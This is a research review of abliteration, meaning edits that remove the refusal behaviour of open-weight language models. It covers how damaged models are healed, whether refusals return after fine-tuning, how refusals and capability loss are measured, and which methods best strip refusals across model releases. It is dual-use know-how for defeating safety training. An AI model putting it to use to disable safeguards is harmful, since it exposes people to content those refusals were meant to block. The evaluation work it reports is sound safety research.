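The best-known example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a prompt, a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, starting from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this training. The loss for one pair is

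−ln σ(β[ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to an answer, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. If the reference gives the better answer a probability of 2% and the worse one 4%, and training moves both to 3%, the bracket rises from 0 to 0.69 and the loss falls. In healing, the reference is the edited model, which is already damaged. The loss does not include the original model, so DPO repairs the damage only if doing so helps raise the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones.

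### Labonne's Llama 3 model

In the June tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, Labonne (2024) edited a version of Llama 3 8B and then tried to "heal" it. The starting model was a merge, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, rather than Meta's own chat model. Labonne chose one refusal direction by checking answers to four harmful prompts, then removed it at full strength from every layer. The edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark in two standard collections.

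DPO training, which took almost seven hours on six graphics processors, recovered most of the loss but did not improve the score on the GSM8K mathematics test. The model had scored 73.54% on that test before the edit, according to *Adding Evaluation Results*, a record of its leaderboard scores. Labonne suggested that the training data may have needed more mathematics.

That suggestion assumes that fine-tuning restores lost skills by teaching them again. If the training had simply reversed the edit's effects, the GSM8K score should have recovered too, even if the data contained little mathematics. Alternatively, the edit may have damaged mathematical ability in a way that was harder to reverse. Results from one model are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

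### Why a score can recover

A benchmark score can rise after fine-tuning because the training repaired what the edit had damaged. It can also rise because the model learned something new while the damage remained, or because the training data included questions like those on the test or answers in the format the scoring program expects.

The last possibility is hard to dismiss for Labonne's starting model. Its release page, *Daredevil-8B* (2024), describes it as a merge designed to maximise its MMLU score, so part of that score may come from a good fit with the test. An edit could disturb that fit, and later training could restore it, with little change in the model's knowledge.

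A useful control is to give the unedited model the same training. Suppose a model scores 70% before an edit, 62% after it and 69% after further training. If the same training raises the unedited model from 70% to 77%, both models have gained 7 points and the edited one is still 8 points behind, so the training hasn't repaired the damage from the edit. If the unedited model instead stays at 70%, the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 1, which is good evidence of repair.

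If fine-tuning raises the score of the unedited control model, the gain could come from new knowledge or a closer fit to the benchmark. Telling these apart requires a second test of the same ability with different questions and a different format. An unchanged control score is uninformative if the model was already near the maximum before fine-tuning.

Labonne reports no such control. No published study appears to have compared the capability scores of an abliterated model and its original after giving both the same training, either. The relevant controlled experiments come from other kinds of training.

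*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) shows how much the control can change a conclusion. The researchers trained models to stop following certain cues in their prompts, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions to see whether the habit returned. In the Gemma models, 19% to 45% of the improvement seemed to disappear, depending on the training method. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model follow cues more. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the losses for every Gemma method were too small to distinguish from random variation. Even with this control, the method that appeared to relapse most on Llama depended on whether they compared plain rates or log-odds.

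In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), DPO recovered benchmark scores without necessarily restoring knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model's average score by 20.52 points, and DPO recovered 10.19 of them. The developers attribute the original loss to faulty reasoning rather than forgotten facts. In the 30-billion-parameter version, MMLU rose by 15.93 points after DPO, but none of the other four categories gained more than half a point. Over the same period, the share of MMLU answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%, which suggests that the model had largely learned to finish its answers.

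The speed of recovery also helps show whether a skill was hidden or erased, because a few training steps are unlikely to teach a complex skill from nothing. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that were fine-tuned until they stopped producing stories with a twist. When researchers reversed the training, these models recovered the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed to learn it, so the fine-tuning had hidden the skill without erasing it.

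*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applied a similar test to a model that had been trained to reason on repeated solutions and lost accuracy after later training. The researchers decided in advance to count the reasoning as suppressed, not lost, if five training updates closed three quarters of the gap. But those updates used correct solutions to new mathematics problems, so they could have taught the model mathematics. A further test trained the model on how to reason, and twenty updates closed 97 to 98% of the gap. The same approach could show whether an abliterated model that fails at GSM8K has lost its mathematical ability or stopped using it.

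### Do refusals come back?

If healing also restores the refusals, it is of little use to someone who wants an unrestricted model. Labonne describes the retrained model as uncensored but gives no refusal rate for it in the tutorial's text.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, provide the most direct evidence. They abliterated five chat models and trained each further in two separate ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 general instruction examples, of which they estimate about 0.1% (some 260) were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. As a control, they also gave the unedited models the supervised training.

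The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Unedited, then supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
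| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

Supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, even though refusals made up only a small part of the data. Reinforcement learning undid almost none of it. The two kinds of training used different data, and the reinforcement learning took smaller steps, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer for the edit in general. Neither result applies directly to DPO, which Glass and colleagues did not test.

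They read the control as confirmation that the training reversed the edit and did not simply make every model refuse more. The control is weak evidence for four of the models, because they already refused at least 96% of the prompts and could hardly refuse more. SOLAR had room to change, and the same training raised the unedited model's refusals from 60% to 79%. The edited SOLAR refused 62% of prompts after training. That is close to its original 60% but 17 points below the unedited model with the same training, so the edit still had some effect.

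Training restored refusals without restoring the weights. Glass and colleagues found that supervised training recovered, on average, about 1% of the edited matrices' original output along the refusal direction, and they conclude that the models worked around the edit. This is reasonable, but the training made only small changes to these matrices. Along the refusal direction, the changes amounted to about 2% of the original strength, so they could not have restored much more than that even if all of them had reversed the edit. The measurement shows that small changes elsewhere were enough to bring refusals back.

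Other research also suggests that training tends to bypass the mechanism behind a behaviour rather than remove it. Young cites a study in which a model learned through DPO to avoid toxic text but kept the capability to produce it. Glass and colleagues did not identify the new mechanism behind refusal in their models. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but did not test this by removing that direction again.

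Their study also has no capability scores, so it can't show whether a model could regain lost abilities without starting to refuse again. They didn't vary the share of refusals in the training data either, so the roughly 260 examples may have caused the whole effect, or any substantial training may partly restore refusals.

### Gentler edits and the need for repair

The performance drop Labonne reported gave later developers a reason to improve the edit. *Projected Abliteration* cites it in arguing for leaving the harmless mean unchanged, and norm preservation was also meant to make damage less likely. If these edits work as intended, they should leave less damage to repair.

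Many edits leave little to repair, including some simple ones. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed a refusal direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 MMLU questions. Five models' scores changed by less than a point, and four of those rose. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 74.8%. With 1,000 questions, a drop of 2.1 points could be due to chance. The test also allowed only four tokens per answer, enough to name an option but not to work through a problem, so it would have missed the kind of loss that Labonne failed to repair.

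A model with a low first-token KL divergence may still need repair. The results below, from Young's 2025 comparison, cover the three models he edited with Heretic that had full benchmark scores from before the edit.

| Model | First-token KL divergence | GSM8K before edit (%) | GSM8K after edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.58 | 40.11 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.89 | 52.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.52 | 48.37 |

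DeepSeek-7B had by far the lowest divergence but lost about 4.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Mistral-7B had the highest divergence and lost almost nothing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but in Young's later study, two edits also did serious damage despite meeting a strict divergence limit. Someone deciding whether a model needs healing would have to test the abilities in question.

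To test whether gentler edits have reduced the need for healing, researchers would need to apply a crude edit and a low-divergence edit to the same model, remove the same share of refusals with each, and compare capability before and after identical training. Labonne's case is weak evidence of how much damage a crude edit does. The drop in capability may have had as much to do with the unusual merged model as with the method, since Arditi and colleagues found little damage from the simple edit on most of their benchmarks.

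Lower divergence might also make an edit less durable. Glass and colleagues used full-strength ablation on the three Llama models, and a search modelled on Heretic, which kept divergence low, on Qwen3-14B and SOLAR. Supervised training undid more of the edit in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR than in any of the Llama models. A weaker edit may leave more of the original refusal mechanism for training to rebuild. But no model received both kinds of edit, and the same training increased SOLAR's refusals even without an edit, so differences between the models may explain the result.

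## Measuring remaining refusal and capability damage

Glass and colleagues counted refusals to test whether an edit had survived further training. A refusal count measures how often a model declines, but not how good its other answers are. First-token KL divergence is similarly incomplete as a measure of damage, because an answer can go wrong after its first token.

### Five outcomes behind one count

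An edited model can respond to a harmful request in five main ways. It can refuse, or it can hedge by giving part of an answer and withholding the rest. It can produce incoherent text. It can comply without competence, which means giving a fluent answer that is wrong or useless. Or it can comply competently. Imagine two edited models that each receive 100 harmful prompts:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
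|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged partial answer | 5 | 30 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 15 |
| Compliance without competence | 15 | 35 |
| Competent compliance | 70 | 10 |

Both models have an attack success rate of 90%, although A gives seven times as many competent answers.

Scoring harm instead of refusal creates the opposite error. Brugere and colleagues point out that a harm classifier labels evasive, off-topic and incoherent replies as safe. Model B's 15 incoherent answers would therefore count as successes for the defence under a harm rating, though they count for the attacker when only refusals are scored. To avoid this, the researchers measure coherence, directness, over-refusal and general knowledge as well as harm, and judge each defence against the strongest attack setting that leaves the model coherent.

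Young's attack success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In his main study of 32 edited models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, WildGuard labelled 32.3% of answers to harmful prompts as refusals, which implies a success rate of about 68% if every other answer counts as a success. The rate would be lower if only harmful answers counted. HarmBench's classifier rated 75.1% of the non-refusals as harmful, which would give a rate of about 51%, and WildGuard rated 55.8% of them as harmful, which would give about 38%.

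Incoherent text explains almost none of this gap. Young used an automatic check for empty answers, heavy repetition and unprintable characters that flagged at most 0.6% of the answers from any original model or any model in his main set of edits. The check would have caught the Llama model that only repeated "Sure" in the optimal-transport experiments, but it can't recognise fluent nonsense. It also initially flagged some coherent answers. Of 162 answers first flagged for long runs of one character, 119 passed a closer check, and many of those were coherent code with long constants or boxes drawn in text characters.

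Cutting answers short probably explains little of the gap either. Young stopped every answer at 512 tokens, and about two thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit. But when he gave the HarmBench classifier only the first 256 tokens, the share of answers it rated harmful fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The gap could also come from hedged or useless answers, prompts that a model can answer harmlessly, or errors by the judges. His outcome categories don't separate these possibilities, because "incomplete" only means that an answer reached the token limit.

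How much hedging matters depends on what the user wants. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate and summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings that describe sexual or violent offences. Gemma 4 refused almost none of these requests but added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations. It would get a nearly perfect score if only refusals were counted. The disclaimer would make no difference to someone seeking dangerous instructions, but a court needs a translation that adds nothing to the original.

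### Keyword matching and model judges

Heretic's search counts an answer as a refusal if any of 33 phrases common in refusals appears in the first 100 tokens. Young expected this method to miss many refusals, partly because of an unreviewed report in Heretic's code repository, in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a model judge found more than 33.

His own results did not show such an undercount. Across 42 edited models, including ten smaller ones, keyword matching marked 32.0% of answers as refusals and WildGuard marked 31.5%. But the two rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, with keyword matching giving the higher rate for 24 models and the lower rate for 18. Someone choosing between two edits with keyword counts of 10 and 15 could easily pick the one that refuses more according to WildGuard.

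The keyword count also rose as it covered more of the answer, from 32.0% for the first 100 tokens to 36.0% for the first 256 and 39.9% for the full answer. The later matches were mainly warnings and disclaimers in long answers that WildGuard classified as compliance. WildGuard's refusal rate hardly changed with length, and was 32.1% for the first 256 tokens.

Keyword matching and WildGuard can count similar numbers of refusals but disagree about which answers are refusals. Among the 20,011 answers that ended before the 512-token limit, keyword matching on the full text marked 51.2% as refusals and WildGuard marked 52.4%. Keyword matching alone marked 2,998 answers as refusals and WildGuard alone marked 3,240, so they disagreed on 31% of the answers, but the disagreements nearly cancelled out in the totals.

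Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual answers and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If p is the observed share of agreements and c is the share expected by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On the edited models in the main study, keywords marked 42.0% of the full answers as refusals and WildGuard marked 32.3%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would indicate refusal for 0.420 × 0.323 = 13.6% of answers and compliance for 0.580 × 0.677 = 39.3%, so they would agree on about 52.8% by chance. They actually agreed on 71.8%, which gives

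κ = (0.718 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.40

Kappa was 0.73 on the original models. Raw agreement was also higher than after editing, at about 92%, so the kappa formula alone does not explain the drop. Both kappas use keywords from the full answer, so late disclaimers contribute to the disagreement. Agreement might be higher for the 100-token window that Heretic uses.

Kappa can be misleading when refusals are rare. Young also tested eight abliterated models published by others. Keyword matching and WildGuard agreed on about 79% of the models' answers, more than in his main study, but kappa was only 0.18. WildGuard found refusals in 6.4% of these answers, so the two methods would have agreed on about 74% by chance.

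### No human labels to settle the disagreement

Model judges agree with each other much better than with keyword matching. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the developer of the Qwen models, had a kappa of 0.90 on the original models and 0.82 on the 42 edited ones. This suggests that both respond to similar features of an answer, but they could also make the same mistakes, such as treating any answer with a strong disclaimer as a refusal. Young cites a hand check in which a model judge overcounted refusals among answers with disclaimers.

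WildGuard may also share some errors with the models it judges. The same developer made WildGuard and the two OLMo models in the study, and trained both OLMo models on data that included about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's training set.

In comparisons, judge models agree with human labels more closely than keyword matching does. In one that Young cites, kappa with human labels was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. But he notes that nobody has validated WildGuard on the output of edited models, and judges can be sensitive to style. In another study he cites, rewriting harmful answers as stories raised WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 12% and the HarmBench classifier's from 12% to 36%. Editing a model could have a similar effect if it makes the answers more hedged or rambling.

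Young did not have people label any answers, so his results can't show whether the keywords or the judges are more accurate. He recommends having people label 100 disputed answers for each pair of models compared, which would estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. He also recommends having them label about 50 answers on which the judges agree, to check for shared errors.

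Refusals are easier to identify in some tasks than in others. Wuhrmann and colleagues used three model judges on their court requests and obtained a multi-rater kappa of about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. A missing translation is probably easier to recognise than an evasive answer to a harmful question. They also sent each request three times because responses to the same prompt varied, and they attribute 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour to random sampling. Young avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable next token, but his refusal rates may not hold for a user who samples several answers and keeps the best.

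### Compliance without competence

Removing a model's refusal does not teach it how to do the tasks it used to refuse. Young summarises three studies that distinguish willingness from skill. In *Ablating Safety* (2026), David and Gervais removed a single direction and measured performance on security tasks. Young reports that unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

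These two scores measure different things, so their ratio has no exact meaning. The task score may have risen only slightly because the model lacked the skill to do better, or because the original model already attempted most of the security tasks, leaving few refusals to remove. Either way, using the rise in unsafe compliance to estimate the rise in skill would give a large overestimate.

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that skill can limit what an abliterated model does. Carleo and colleagues asked abliterated coding models to insert vulnerabilities into software. The models complied, but Young reports that their success rate depended on their size. If so, the same reduction in refusals would be more dangerous in a larger model, and counting refusals would not reveal the difference.

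A model can also lose skill when an attack gets past its refusals. This loss is hard to measure on harmful prompts because the unedited model gives no answer to compare against. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, avoids the problem by training models to refuse harmless topics. Researchers can then jailbreak the models and check whether the answers are right. According to Young, accuracy fell by up to 92%, but that is the worst case across a range of jailbreaks and does not show how much skill models usually lose from abliteration.

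### Damage after the first token

Many answers to harmless prompts begin predictably, so an edited model can produce the usual opening and still make mistakes in the reasoning or code that follows.

Teacher-forced divergence covers the whole answer. The original model first answers a set of harmless prompts. The edited model then reads each answer one token at a time, and researchers record the probability that it gives to each next token. For an answer with T tokens, where p_t is the original model's probability for token t and q_t is the edited model's, the divergence is

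(1/T) · [ln(p₁/q₁) + ln(p₂/q₂) + … + ln(p_T/q_T)]

Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Both models give exactly the same probabilities for the first token, so the first-token KL divergence is zero. For each of the other nine, the original gives the token in its answer a probability of 0.8 and the edited model gives it 0.6. The teacher-forced divergence is

(9/10) · ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.26

Across 56 edited models, Young found almost no rank correlation between first-token KL divergence and the change in average score on his five capability benchmarks (−0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.24). For teacher-forced divergence, the correlation was −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24), so models with larger divergence tended to have worse changes in score.

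His limit of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence may have weakened the first of these correlations, because a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. Among edits within this limit, lower divergence did not predict better capability, but a divergence of 3 could still be a useful warning of capability damage.

Five of his edits illustrate the difference between the two measures:

| Edited model | Method | First-token KL divergence | Teacher-forced divergence | Average capability change (points) |
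|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-2409 | Difference in means | 0.099 | 0.004 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | MPOA | 0.069 | 0.007 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | ARA | 0.049 | 0.055 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ARA | 0.085 | 0.279 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | ARA | 0.099 | 0.161 | +0.2 |

The OLMo edit had about half the first-token divergence of the Mistral edit but did far more damage. The edited OLMo model's score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 44.0% to 30.8%. Teacher-forced divergence correctly ranks the Mistral edit as less damaging, but it is a rough guide at best. Gemma-2-27B had the second-highest teacher-forced divergence in the table, yet its average score did not fall. The smallest changes in the last column are within the benchmarks' margin of error.

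Some teacher-forced divergence is a sign that the edit worked. Young measured it on 350 harmless prompts, including 250 from XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly refuse requests that only sound dangerous. If the original model refused one of these, the edited model had to predict that refusal. An edit that removed over-refusal would make the refusal less likely and so increase the divergence, even though the model had become more useful. Over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of his 42 main edits, so this probably happened at least occasionally.

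The measure can also understate damage. Under teacher forcing, the edited model always reads the original model's previous tokens instead of its own. In normal use, a mistake early in a calculation becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and further mistakes may follow. The measure doesn't capture this accumulation because teacher forcing removes each mistake before the model predicts the next token. Answers to everyday questions also don't test mathematics or programming thoroughly, so benchmarks are still necessary, although they cover only the abilities their designers chose to test.

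### Side effects on decisions

An edit could also change a model's judgement without lowering any benchmark score. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and used a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate transcript to predict whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision.

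The study compared the original and abliterated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions, with five a week for each of 60 companies over 18 weeks. None refused, and the original and abliterated versions received the same prompts, so a loss of refusals does not explain the differences between them.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
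| Predictions of a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Average stated confidence (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words of concession such as "although", per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Length of self-criticism (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |

The best-supported result is the shift towards optimism. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in both models and among both large and medium-sized companies. The predicted fall in low-confidence answers didn't occur, because none of the models gave many such answers to begin with. The result on uncertain language is exploratory, since Fafuła finalised the word list only after the run.

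Qwen's confidence rose substantially, while Gemma's fell by less than one hundredth of the scale. Fafuła also emphasises that these changes were in opposite directions, but Gemma's, though statistically distinguishable from zero, is too small to matter much in practice.

Greater optimism did not improve the predictions. No model had any skill at the task, and the market rose 15.4% over the weeks with available results. For the large companies, the edited Gemma did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse when it fell, as expected of a model that predicts rises more often.

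Fafuła argues that the shifts do not come from a loss of capability, because the edited models still followed the required format. All four models gave only valid answers, and the edited Qwen did as well as the original on the other format checks. But these checks show only that the models could follow instructions, and don't rule out damage to how the models weigh evidence.

The same publisher, huihui-ai, made both edited models. This kept the source of the edits constant, but the shifts could be specific to that publisher's procedure. The study also had no control model with a similar-sized edit along a random direction, so it can't show whether the shifts come from removing refusal in particular or from changing the weights at all.

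### Differences that come from the software

Published copies of a model can differ in more than their weights. The edited Gemma came with an older chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the format a model expects, and this older version garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem by comparing the number of tokens each model received, then discarded all the results for that model and ran it again with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, which compared models compressed with different tools, repeated predictions on the same evidence disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the final study.

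Young found a similar fault when he remeasured his finished Gemma-2-27B edits. Their first-token KL divergences were between 0.40 and 0.49, above his limit of 0.1. The saved files were missing a setting, so the software calculated attention differently for the edited models than for the original. Restoring the setting without changing the weights reduced the divergences to between 0.067 and 0.106. Without this check, he could have mistaken a software difference for severe damage from the edits.

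### When harmless refusals are the target

In the Swiss court project, Wuhrmann and colleagues had a legitimate reason to abliterate Llama 3.3 70B. They used Heretic and guided its search with 50 requests that the model had refused and that were not in their benchmark. On the court requests, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero. Disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%, which is unsurprising because the search minimised refusals rather than disclaimers.

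They report little loss in the quality of the model's work, but this is hard to verify because their judges agreed only roughly about quality. The team left quality out of the benchmark's main measures for that reason. They also report a drop in truthfulness, as Arditi and colleagues did for the simple edit.

The most serious side effect was that the edited model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests outside the court's work, though it kept most of its general ability. This happened even though the edit was selected on legitimate requests. Joad and colleagues likewise found that ablating a safety direction reduces both over-refusal and the refusal of harmful prompts.

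Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested a less drastic fix on 500 of the requests. They gave the unedited model a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court, which halved refusals and reduced disclaimers but worked less well than editing the weights.

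## How the methods compare across models and releases

Most results so far are hard to compare because researchers tested their own methods on models they chose, with their own prompts and definitions of success. For example, Winninger measured an attack success rate of 7% after ablating the difference in means from Qwen3 8B, while Young measured 75% on the same model after a Heretic edit. Both the edits and the scoring differed. Winninger counted only harmful answers as successes, whereas Young counted any response without refusal phrases. A fair comparison has to run several methods on the same models and score them in the same way. Young has done this twice, first with four tools and later with several methods inside Heretic.

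### Four tools on sixteen models

Young's 2025 comparison covered 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. Heretic edited all 16, DECCP 11, ErisForge 9 and FailSpy's abliterator 5, although he did not try some of the missing combinations. He also measured how much ability three of the models lost when edited with three of the tools. The table gives the average change in percentage points. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

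| Tool | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM8K, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heretic | −0.78 | −0.56 | −7.81 | −18.81 to −0.15 |
| DECCP | −0.61 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.99 to +1.51 |
| ErisForge | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.23 |

Young concludes that mathematics is the ability most sensitive to abliteration, and suggests that mathematics and refusal may share parts of the model. However, the spread in GSM8K scores depends heavily on Heretic's edit of Yi-1.5-9B. Without that edit, the largest drop would be 4.47 points, and seven of the remaining eight changes are about as small as the test's margin of error.

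A mathematics score can also fall sharply even if mathematical ability has no special link to refusal, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If an edit lowers a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 92%, its score on eight-step problems falls from about 66% to 51%, while its score on one-step questions falls by only 3 points.

Across the eight models with refusal counts, those that still refused more often after editing also tended to have a higher first-token KL divergence (correlation 0.87). Within a single model, a stronger edit usually lowers refusals and raises divergence, so the opposite pattern across models suggests that Heretic's edit worked better on some than on others. However, two models with divergences above 1.6 account for much of the correlation.

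Young also suggests that models trained only with direct preference optimisation are easier to abliterate, because Zephyr-7B-beta, the one such model in the study, refused the fewest prompts after editing. But Zephyr's developers did not train it for safety, so it may have had few refusals to remove, and Young gives no count from before the edit. The training method also predicted refusals poorly among the other models. Mistral-7B and StableLM-2-12B both received supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, yet after editing Mistral-7B refused 16 of 100 prompts and StableLM-2-12B refused 54.

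The keyword list may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B, with 42 refusals, looked like one of the most resistant models. On another set of 150 harmful prompts, the list marked half of an abliterated Qwen2.5-7B's answers as refusals, while a trained classifier marked none and labeled many of them as answers with disclaimers. The edit may also have been poor, since MPOA left the same model refusing 13.8% of new prompts at a far lower divergence in Young's later study.

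### Five pairs of releases

In the later study, Young tested Weidmann's claim that directional ablation increasingly fails on new models. Young paired an older and a newer release from each of four model families and added a smaller Qwen pair. The releases in each main pair were 9 to 23 months apart.

Young edited every model with difference-in-means ablation, MPOA, SOM ablation and ARA, using 100-trial searches with a first-token KL divergence limit of 0.1. He used WildGuard to judge the answers to 972 new harmful prompts. He predicted that every method would leave more refusal in the newer model, and that ARA would lose less of its effectiveness than the directional methods.

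Share of harmful prompts refused (%), older release → newer release:

| Pair | Unedited | Difference in means | MPOA | SOM ablation | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
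| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

The first prediction failed because, in each of the four main pairs, at least one method left less refusal on the newer model. In the small pair, every method left more refusal on the newer model, but this did not hold when Young repeated the searches with a second seed.

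The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. The two unedited models refuse about equally often, but residual refusal after MPOA rose from 3.6% on the older model to 65.0% on the newer one. Difference-in-means and SOM ablation also left more refusal on the newer model. ARA left slightly less, 10.8% on the newer model compared with 13.3% on the older one. Testing the pair only with MPOA would therefore make the newer release look far more robust, although ARA shows almost no change.

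In the main Qwen pair, by contrast, ARA's residual refusal rose by 34.4 percentage points, more than the average rise of 10.7 points for the three directional methods. The difference is 23.6 points, but its 95% interval, which allows for variation between searches, runs from −5.9 to +53.1, so the result does not show that ARA lost more effectiveness than the directional methods. Young's ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 40.4% of the prompts, while one published by someone else refused 26.4%. Using the second edit would reduce ARA's increase to about 20 points.

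The methods sometimes differed more clearly than the releases did. MPOA left less refusal than difference-in-means ablation on all ten models, by a median of 29 points, although the search covered the same range of layers and strengths for both. This is probably because MPOA changes the model's behavior on harmless prompts less, so a stronger edit can stay within the divergence limit.

No method was best on every model. MPOA left the least refusal on five models, ARA on four and SOM ablation on one. Young's version of SOM ablation used four directions and a narrower search than the original, so the results may understate how well that method works.

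For an attacker who tries every method, only the lowest figure for each model matters. In the OLMo pair, that figure rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, an increase of about 7 points, compared with 61 points for MPOA alone. It rose from 3.9% to 14.0% in the main Qwen pair, barely changed in Mistral Small, and fell from 26.6% to 0.6% in Gemma.

### Newer models that already refused more

Some newer models refused more prompts than their predecessors before any edit. The refusal rate of Qwen3.8-27B was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of Qwen2.5-32B, and the gap was 17.9 points in Mistral Small and 16.4 in the small Qwen pair. In Gemma and OLMo it was about 1 point. A newer model that also refuses more after an edit may do so only because it refused more to begin with.

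Young's adjustment subtracts the gap between the unedited models from the gap between the edited ones. For MPOA in the main Qwen pair, the result is about −3 points (10.1 − 13.1), so the newer model's higher starting refusal could account for the whole increase. The adjustment lowers ARA's increase in that pair from 34.4 to 21.3 points. In the OLMo pair, it barely changes the average increase for the directional methods, which is 36.0 points after adjustment.

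Subtracting the models' original refusal rates can mislead when an edit removes nearly all refusals. Suppose one model refuses 60% of prompts and another 80%, and editing brings both down to 5%. The adjusted difference is −20 points, although the edited models refuse equally often. Similarly, the directional methods left nearly the same refusal rate on both Mistral Small releases, but the adjustment makes the newer one look 19.2 points easier to edit.

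Young therefore also calculated the share of prompts refused by each original model that the edited model still refused. In the example, these shares would be about 8% and 6% if all the remaining refusals were on prompts that the original had refused. After directional edits, the share was 43.4 points higher on the newer OLMo model and 13.5 points higher on the newer small Qwen model. In the other pairs, it changed by less than 7 points. Only the OLMo increase was too large for variation between searches to explain.

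### How the choice of prompts changed the Gemma result

Of the 972 harmful prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. In the Gemma pair, the two sources gave opposite results. After directional edits, the newer model refused 6.8 points fewer of the public prompts than the older one, but 49.3 points more of the code requests. The overall change is the average of these, weighted by the number of prompts:

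(772 × (−6.8) + 200 × 49.3) / 972 ≈ +4.7

This small increase does not match the change in either group. The unedited models show a similar split. The newer one's refusal rate was 5.7 points lower on the public prompts and 27.0 points higher on the code requests, so Gemma 4 had probably become stricter about malicious code in particular.

The average also includes the difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B, which left refusal at the original model's level. Without that method, the overall change for directional edits is −1.1 points. Other researchers have attributed similar failures in Gemma 3 to a few extreme coordinates that dominate the estimated direction. But Young found extreme normalisation factors in both Gemma models, so this explanation alone does not show why the edit failed only on the newer one.

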